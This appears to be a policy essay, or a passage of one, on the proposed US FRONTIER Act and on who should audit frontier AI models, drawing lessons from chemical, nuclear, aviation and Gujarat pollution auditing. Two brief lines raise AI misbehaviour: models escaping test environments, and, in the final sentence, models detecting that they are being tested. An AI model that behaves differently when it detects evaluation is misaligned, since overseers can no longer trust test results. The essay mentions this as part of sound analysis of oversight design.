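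Published criteria and written reasons also make a law more stable, because companies can plan around them and courts can use them to tell a safety decision from a political one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, lists a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting a model among its principles for federal law (ARI). The FRONTIER Act mostly meets that requirement, although a developer might have to wait weeks for court review. Three Republicans and three Democrats originally sponsored the bill, which makes it less likely that either party will prioritize repeal.

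Funding is the bill's weakest point. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that the bill creates the under secretary in a single line of its definitions. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. The July bill has neither provision and never mentions CAISI. It lets the under secretary charge large developers for the cost of registration, but not for the much larger job of writing rules and supervising IVOs.

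The office would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, rules for IVOs and criteria for significant changes to a model. It would first need a head, staff and office space. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation, which would save time but leave the official dependent on the secretary. According to the Canary Institute's analysis, the appointee would serve at will and have no budget.

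Supporters can fairly reply that Congress usually provides money in separate spending bills, so even the June draft's $100 million only authorized spending. Restoring the June text on funding and hiring would also be easy. Even then, a later Congress that disliked the law could deny the office money without repealing anything. To protect the office, legislators could let it fund itself by charging the largest developers fees. A fee equal to 0.5% of AI spending over 36 months would bring in $60 million from Tamarack alone. Fees would make the office less dependent on annual budgets but would also give it a financial interest in the industry's growth.

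### Could the courts strike it down?

Developers who objected to a federal law would probably argue first that it violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that prevent publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

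The free-speech argument would be strongest for a developer that wanted to publish its model's weights. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech and that the government couldn't require a licence to publish it. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but never issued a final ruling. A developer could argue that model weights deserve the same protection. The government would reply that people read source code to understand and discuss it, while almost nobody reads the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. The government's argument seems better, but no high court has settled the question.

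A company that sells access to a closed model would have more difficulty challenging an order to switch off its service on free-speech grounds, because such an order mainly regulates what a product does, even if the product's output is text. The government also has a much stronger case when it can show a specific danger. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. The judge's ruling supports the government's legal position, but the case also shows that an order can do little once the material is public, which would be true of published model weights as well.

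If a court treated publishing weights as speech, the FRONTIER Act's delay before judicial review would become a serious weakness. The Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a film censorship system had to provide a prompt decision by a judge. The bill lets courts hear immediate claims that its section on emergency orders is unconstitutional, but it is less clear whether a developer could immediately challenge a particular order on those grounds. Adding a hearing before a judge within, say, ten days would reduce this risk with little loss of safety, because the order could stay in force until the hearing.

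Compulsory reports raise a different free speech problem, because the government would be forcing companies to speak. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court objected that companies had to give opinions on a controversial subject. A frontier developer could make the same objection to a requirement to predict catastrophes. But the government can more easily require companies to disclose facts about a product, such as which tests they ran and what they found. The bill would require both facts and judgments, so a court might uphold some of its reporting duties and strike down others.

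The Canary Institute warns that the bill doesn't tie its override of state law to its federal duties. If a court struck down the duties alone, states might remain unable to impose their own, which could leave the public worse off than if Congress had done nothing. An ordinary severability clause, which preserves the rest of a law when one part is struck down, wouldn't solve this. The bill would need a sentence ending the override if the federal duties were no longer in force.

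A statute would face fewer administrative law problems than the government's current approach. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. The FRONTIER Act gives the commerce secretary explicit power over frontier models, so the secretary wouldn't have to rely on a law written for something else. The bill also sends disputes over fines to ordinary courts, which avoids the limits the Supreme Court set in 2024 on agencies' power to impose fines through their own judges.

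Courts would scrutinize the under secretary's regulations more closely. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. If the under secretary decided that loss of control included every escape from a test environment, a judge could disagree. The rules on minimum requirements would be safer because Congress would have expressly told the office to write them. Even so, the office would have to consult the public and respond to serious objections within 180 days, and a hurried rule with weak reasoning is easy to challenge.

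A developer might also argue that Congress can't give regulatory power to private IVOs. The bill addresses this objection by leaving licences, rules and emergency orders to officials. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where a private company helped run a telephone subsidy programme but the agency made the final decisions.

### Would the leading companies write the rules for themselves?

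Axios reported in December that Trump's adviser David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the officials meant to supervise it. Established companies may welcome costly rules because smaller competitors can't afford them.

The FRONTIER Act's tiers would make it a poor way for Anthropic and OpenAI to keep out start-ups, which is a good answer to the simplest form of this objection. The Canary Institute estimates that the top tier contains about five companies, and they would pay for the IVOs. Fernhill would only have to write reports. A company would face the heaviest duties only after spending $10 billion on AI, and by then it could afford an assessor.

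Capture could take a less obvious form, though. The leading companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models, so they would greatly influence what counts as an adequate framework and might steer the minimum requirements towards what they already do. OpenAI's support for compulsory audits would fit this theory, since it had already promised to admit outside assessors and would like its rivals to have the same expense, but it would also fit a sincere belief that audits are useful. Amodei's support for a power to block training is harder to explain as self-interest, because the government could use that power against Anthropic, as it used export controls in June.

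Many critics of the companies want stricter law for much the same reason that Sacks wants less. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked Congress to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards (ARI (2026)). The FRONTIER Act would partly do this. Officials would set minimum requirements and approve the IVOs' methods, but each developer would still write its own thresholds.

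The voluntary review is at least as open to capture as the FRONTIER Act would be. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a framework that the public still can't read. Under the act, the under secretary would have to publish draft rules and accept comments from anyone, including the start-ups that Sacks worries about and the hospitals that a model capable of hacking could endanger. Large companies would still send more lawyers, but their opponents could see what the companies had asked for.

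### Speed and the loss of state laws

The FRONTIER Act wouldn't normally slow releases much, because it has no approval process. Tamarack could publish its report and release Juniper on the same day. The Senate draft could cause longer delays, depending on how often the government used its power to block a release. Amodei's proposed wait would deliberately slow AI research. Whether that is good or bad depends on how dangerous one thinks the next models will be, and on whether Chinese developers would use the time to catch up.

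The law would take effect slowly. If the president signed the July text on 1 March 2027, the first regulations would be due by 28 August, and large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors. If the under secretary licensed the first available IVO in December 2027, Tamarack could wait until December 2028 to hire one, almost two years after the signing. Developers might release several generations of models in that time.

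The section overriding state laws has no such delay, so California, New York and Illinois could lose the power to enforce their frameworks on the day the president signed the bill, a year before the federal framework duty began. The Institute for Security and Technology warned of this gap in its criticism of OpenAI's blueprint. Congress could close it by keeping each state rule in force until the matching federal rule applied.

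It is a little unclear how much state law the bill would override. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. A state could argue that its existing obligations aren't new. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so the sponsors evidently meant to override them. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce laws that don't single out AI developers.

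The July bill's override of state laws is narrower than the one in the June draft but could last much longer, because it has no end date. The June version would have ended after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The July bill's narrower scope won over some critics. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall because of its sweeping effect on state laws. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed that draft but endorsed the July bill, according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent audits, also praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in another Capitol Releases document. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical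 Changes*, ARI still objected to the override of state laws and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations.

As written, the FRONTIER Act would be stronger in most respects than the state laws it would replace. It would cover stolen weights, impose larger fines, assess the top tier's policies on their merits and allow emergency orders. The states would lose their existing rules and, more importantly, the chance to improve on them. For example, Illinois added an audit requirement seven months after New York's governor signed a law without one. If Congress had overridden state frontier laws in 2025, the federal bill might have had no state audit requirement to copy.

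The three state laws are so similar that it is hard to justify permanently replacing them with rules from a federal office that has no budget. A federal floor, as in Trahan's revisions and the SAFE AI outline, would also protect the public if a future administration stopped enforcing the federal law, because states could still enforce their own.

### Where the bills stand

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. Obernolte, Trahan and the others would have to reintroduce their bills. New York's and Illinois's laws start to apply on 1 January 2027, so the new Congress will be deciding whether to override rules already in force in three states.

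Democrats are preparing to take control of Congress in January. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote, which should help proposals that preserve state laws. Cruz will no longer control the Senate Commerce Committee's agenda. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto anything that passes. Democrats would need many Republican votes to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

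State law is the most obvious bargaining point. Trump wants a single national standard, and many supporters of stricter regulation want federal powers that his September accord with the companies didn't provide. A compromise might override state reporting rules for a few years in return for funded assessors and the power to issue corrective orders. The state rules would return if Congress didn't renew the law. Either side could also prefer to wait, which would leave companies under state laws and a voluntary federal review, and the commerce secretary without a clear statutory procedure for stopping a dangerous model.

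## Who should do the checking?

In other industries, private safety checks have worked when the checker had a strong reason to find the truth and a public regulator could act on the results. They have worked badly when companies could shop for a lenient checker or faced no penalty for failing. Most plans for AI would rely at least partly on private assessors, so who hires and pays them matters a great deal.

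There are four main options for checking advanced AI models. A public agency could employ its own testers, or the government could license private verifiers. Federally funded research centres, which universities and other private organisations run under long-term government contracts, could do the testing for an agency. Courts and insurers could instead make developers pay for harm after it happens, leaving developers to decide how careful to be.

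| | Public agency | Licensed verifier | Research centre | Courts and insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The developer | The government | The developer, through damages and premiums |
| Who chooses the assessor | The agency sends its own staff | The developer, from a licensed list, unless the law has officials assign one | The sponsoring department | Victims decide whether to sue; insurers choose their inspectors |
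| What happens if the assessor errs | Hearings and political pressure; lawsuits rarely succeed | Officials can withdraw its licence | The agency can overrule it or end the contract | A higher court can reverse a ruling; an insurer loses its own money |
| Whom it can hire | Specialists willing to accept capped pay | Specialists at market pay | Specialists at better pay than the civil service offers | Expert witnesses, and underwriters with few past losses to study |

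Developers could also keep deciding for themselves when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply those assessors look. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a system in which developers make these choices based on where they think the results will be most useful. That is a sensible way to organise research, but it allows a developer that expects bad results to put off the assessment.

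### The case for licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, worked out much of the theory behind licensed verifiers with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they proposed that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Officials would supervise the regulators and revoke the licence of any that let standards slip.

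The attraction of independent verifiers is that officials would only need to know whether the verifiers were getting results, not how to test a frontier model. The verifiers could pay whatever it takes to hire people who understand the technology. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach. He argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes", according to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

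The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier, give similar reasons. *Frequently Asked Questions*, which Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office wrote for the June draft of the bill, calls private organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The sponsors also wanted state attorneys general to share enforcement, so that a failure in Washington wouldn't disable the whole system. Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would abandon costly promises, supports the bill partly because outside evaluators could build expertise faster than an administration improvising in a crisis.

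Speed and pay are advantages, but the promise of accountability for outcomes is much weaker because the outcomes that matter most are rare. Suppose a careless verifier approves models that carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. It has about a 90% chance (0.99 to the power of 10) of going ten years without one. Until a catastrophe happened, its record would look the same as a careful rival's, and it would probably be cheaper and quicker. Officials could judge verifiers by their methods instead, but they would then need the expertise that this system is meant to let them do without.

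### The case for an agency like the aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, and can ground the plane afterwards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that cars, aircraft and drugs are the best comparison for today's AI, because all of them are essential to the economy and can kill many people if badly designed or operated. For models above a computing threshold, he proposes compulsory testing in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release.

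Amodei accepts that either an agency or licensed private evaluators could run the tests. He takes the power to refuse approval from aviation, and most of his proposal would stay the same whoever ran the tests. The argument for giving an agency the testing as well as the power to refuse approval is that its staff have no client to keep happy. They can also compare models from every developer, which helps them notice when one company's results look too good.

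Amodei himself raises the usual objection, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and useless. Federal pay limits make this worse. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the limit for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times the limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. CAISI's appropriation was about $15 million a year when Trahan's office described the June draft. METR recorded almost five times that amount in new funding commitments over six months.

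Neither problem is inevitable. Congress could raise CAISI's budget and pay, as the June draft proposed, and UK AISI has shown that a government body can find weaknesses in the leading models. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that federal hiring rules would slow recruitment even at a larger CAISI. The federation argues that a research centre outside the civil service could attract people who would never join an agency but want to do work that serves the public and that they can publish.

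An agency that makes a mistake seldom faces consequences. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that crash victims couldn't sue the government over the FAA's certification of an aircraft, because deciding how closely to check manufacturers was a matter of policy. Congress can hold hearings and replace officials, but it usually does so after something has gone badly wrong. Officials may also be too cautious, since a regulator gets more blame for approving a dangerous product than for delaying a good one.

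The Trump administration has ruled out this approach for now. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the disclaimer in the June order ruled out an "FDA for AI", but that someone could later build a compulsory system on the order's secret benchmark. The second claim is only partly right, because an approval system would also need a standard that a model must pass.

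### Research centres that already work for the government

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed a way to get outside expertise without letting developers pay for it. Its main criticism of the June order is that the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and applies it, so nobody outside the government can catch a mistake.

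Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint some of its existing research centres as assessors. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have security clearances, secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict work for outsiders, so they don't depend on developers for income. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do in the FedRAMP programme for cloud services. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the June order sets none.

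This would stop developers from choosing their own examiners, but it would do less to make the examiners independent of the government. The Federation of American Scientists counts the centres' working relationships with the agencies as a strength, but the NSA sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Asking that centre whether the NSA set its threshold too high would create a conflict of interest, a little like asking Coldbrook, the invented testing firm, to criticise the company that will choose next year's tester. A centre with a different sponsor would be a better choice for that question.

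The existing centres may also lack the right skills. In its earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists argued that the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defence and doesn't do the comprehensive evaluation of frontier models that NIST needs. That matters less for a review limited to hacking than it would if the government began to test for biological or loss-of-control risks.

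The earlier proposal was for a new centre under the Commerce Department. A prototype with a few dozen researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For comparison, the Software Engineering Institute has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up, which is a long time in AI. Critics have also complained that agencies renew contracts for such centres without looking hard at the alternatives, so a bad assessor might keep its contract for years.

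### Paying for harm afterwards

A developer that is liable for all the damage its model does has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no official has to work out which precautions those are. An insurer that covers the developer would want to inspect it, and would charge a careless company more. The June draft would have left product liability claims in place alongside its new rules.

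The logic fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Fernhill, the invented start-up, might have $2 billion in assets when its model causes $500 billion of damage. The victims would recover at most 0.4% of their losses. If the chance of such an accident were 1%, the expected loss would be $5 billion for the public but only $20 million for Fernhill, so Fernhill would have little reason to spend $100 million on prevention. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but only up to the amount someone is willing to insure.

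Victims also have to prove who hurt them. A hospital that loses its network to an AI-assisted attack may never learn which model the attackers used, let alone show that better safeguards would have stopped them. Insurers set prices from past losses, and they have no record of an AI catastrophe, so a premium for that risk would be close to a guess.

Courts are much better suited to smaller, more frequent harms, where victims can identify the product and the company can pay. They can also force a company to hand over documents, as California is trying to do in its case against OpenAI. These are good reasons to keep liability alongside any system of checks, but a remedy that begins after the harm comes too late for the worst accidents.

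### What happened when the chemical industry regulated itself

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is probably the closest parallel to the voluntary commitments. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% in a decade. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one board member said it encouraged companies to comply but did not force them.

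King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the government's public register of toxic releases for 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, since a pound of arsenic is much worse than a pound of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business.

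Dirtier companies were more likely to join. After joining, members cut their emissions more slowly than non-members did. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully advertised its progress even though non-members were improving faster.

This doesn't prove that the programme made its members worse. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that followed the same firms over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The safer conclusion is that the researchers found no sign that the programme sped up its members' improvement. They suspected that membership hid poor performance by giving good and bad performers the same badge.

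By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Those changes may have helped, but the 2000 results cover the earlier version, which had no outside verification. That version had much in common with the Seoul commitments, in which companies set their own thresholds and judge their own compliance.

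### Why nuclear operators accept intrusive inspections

Nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its members fund it and their chief executives sit on its board, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Yet Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

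INPO's teams include experienced staff from other power companies. They measure a plant against a standard stricter than the law, write a confidential report and give the plant an overall score. If a company ignores the findings, INPO's chief executive goes to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. INPO's *The Role of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (2025) adds that when its staff learn of a breach of federal rules, INPO must make sure the NRC hears about it.

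Several pressures make companies listen to INPO. The NRC can shut a plant down. A mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants receives INPO's reports, and the results affect what members pay. The Price-Anderson Act makes each operator contribute to the cost of a serious accident at any other operator's plant, an arrangement that the nuclear commentator Devanney calls a "suicide pact". He also thinks a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure. Safety also tends to save operators money directly. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

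The American industry has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, and its typical plant now runs at more than 93% of capacity. It's hard to know how much credit INPO deserves for this, because every operator joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC was also tightening its rules after 1979. INPO and the NRC also both failed to catch a serious problem in time at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the reactor's steel lid.

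Private checking can also weaken public checking. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) reports that in 1982 the NRC cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing something similar. Congress's auditors found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections at the time of the report. But they did find about a dozen cases in two years in which the NRC didn't issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. People living near the plants might not have known about the problems in those cases.

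In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, the watchdog group POGO made the harsher charge that the NRC had let serious safety problems go unfixed for years. In 2026, Nieh defended a plan for fewer NRC inspections partly on the grounds that the industry's own safety culture is strong.

INPO has less influence over new companies. Only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. Newer AI developers might also hold back from joining a club founded by OpenAI and Anthropic.

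### How Boeing came to check its own work

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for decades to help examine airliners, because it could never afford enough engineers to examine every part itself. For much of that time, the FAA appointed those employees. Under a new arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing chose which of its employees acted for the FAA, and it continued to pay and supervise them.

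The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down and relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made the software about four times as powerful during development, and important FAA officials didn't know. A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

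The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in this role who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

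Congress changed the system that December. The FAA must now approve the employees Boeing selects, and they can speak to the agency directly. Managers who interfere with these employees face penalties. The FAA can't delegate approval of certain critical features until its own staff have checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. In 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still influence the employees' pay.

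The 737 MAX case supports the usual lesson that companies shouldn't certify themselves, but it is also a problem for people who want an FAA for AI. The FAA had full legal power to refuse the aircraft but didn't know enough to use it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts after Boeing objected. The prospect of paying for a crash didn't make Boeing careful enough either, though the MAX's grounding eventually cost it around $20 billion.

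### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Most of this evidence comes from comparing cases that differ in many ways, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories there with a high potential for pollution must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to rotate after three years and could lose their certificates for false reports. By the time of the study, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was often less than the measurements cost.

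The researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly put about half under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
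- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old rules. For one air pollutant, auditors had reported 7% of those factories above the legal limit, but the colleges' measurements put 59% above it. Auditors had reported 73% of the factories as just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in the old system were false reports of compliance.

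The new rules cut that to about 5%. The same audit firms, working under both systems at once, reported more honestly when the factory hadn't hired them. The problem was therefore mostly the incentives, not a shortage of honest or competent people.

Factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst polluters released less into the water. That figure depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old rules, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme readings count for less. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. It had used those penalties in the year before the study, cutting off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

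Duflo and colleagues changed all the rules at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had some effect of its own. They also argue that the rules depended on each other. A factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and an auditor who needed the factory's business next year might falsify readings despite the risk of a re-check.

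### When private checking worked

A public authority backed the checkers in both successful cases. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, and the NRC could close a reactor. The chemical association had no such backing in the 1990s. The FAA had similar power but still failed, because the people who knew about the danger worked for Boeing. The authority therefore needs its own way to get the facts, such as Gujarat's surprise visits or the NRC inspectors stationed at each plant, who have to read INPO's reports.

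It is less clear whether companies should pay for their own checking. Gujarat's auditors became honest when factories stopped choosing and paying them, but INPO's members have always funded it. This probably works for INPO because each nuclear company wants it to be strict with the others, since one bad accident could ruin them all. A dyeing factory in Surat gains nothing from a strict audit of the factory next door. So a company-funded checker can work if the companies share a strong interest in catching the careless ones. Otherwise, it is safer if they don't pay the checker.

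AI companies share a reputation, and a disaster at one would probably bring harsh rules for all of them. But they don't insure each other, and one may gain customers when a rival is embarrassed. Nuclear utilities could open their control rooms to one another because they mostly served separate regions and didn't compete much. Anthropic would be unlikely to let engineers from OpenAI, a direct competitor, spend two weeks with an unreleased model.

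This makes Gujarat the better guide for AI. Under both the July text of the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois audit law, the developer chooses and pays the assessor, as happened in Gujarat before the experiment. Trahan's November revisions would have the government assign evaluators instead. Adding a central fund and random re-checks would bring the system even closer to the one that worked in Gujarat. Research centres that take no money from developers would be well suited to do the re-checks.

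### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Gujarat's auditors were checking the air pollutant against a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent teams with the same equipment would get similar readings. But there is no agreed unit for a model's ability to deceive people or help build a weapon. If one team gets a model to break into a network and another can't, the second team may be dishonest or just less skilled. Re-checking can catch an assessor who makes up results, but it can't catch the error if the whole profession is using the wrong test.

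Aviation and nuclear regulators also learned much of what they know from accidents. Investigators have examined crashed aircraft for about a century, and many FAA rules exist because of a particular crash. Frontier AI has had a few years of break-ins and near misses, which developers have often disclosed late. Inspectors can't yet tell which warning signs come before a disaster, so they may spend most of their time on the wrong ones.

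Another problem is that AI models change faster than aircraft or reactors. The MAX took about five years to certify, and airlines will fly it for decades. In 1991 INPO visited each plant about once every 17 months, and a reactor doesn't change much between visits. A leading AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. An assessor who arrives for each launch will always be rushed, so a permanent presence inside the company, like the one METR now has at Anthropic, probably suits AI better than periodic visits. But staff who stay for years make friends and get used to how the company does things, which random assignment is supposed to prevent.

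Random assignment also needs many assessors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the experiment's first year. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model properly, and people at several of them know the developers' staff well. If there were four qualified assessors and five large developers, each developer would soon have met every assessor, and the government could hardly disqualify a bad assessor without leaving a developer unexamined.

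An AI model is easier to recheck than a factory's emissions, because a developer can keep an exact copy and give it to a second team months later, whereas smoke disperses before anyone can measure it again. Surprise checks are harder to arrange for AI. Gujarat's factories knew the date of each audit and could run their cleaning equipment that day, so the colleges turned up unannounced. An evaluator can hide the date of a test from a developer, but the model may still detect that it is being tested.
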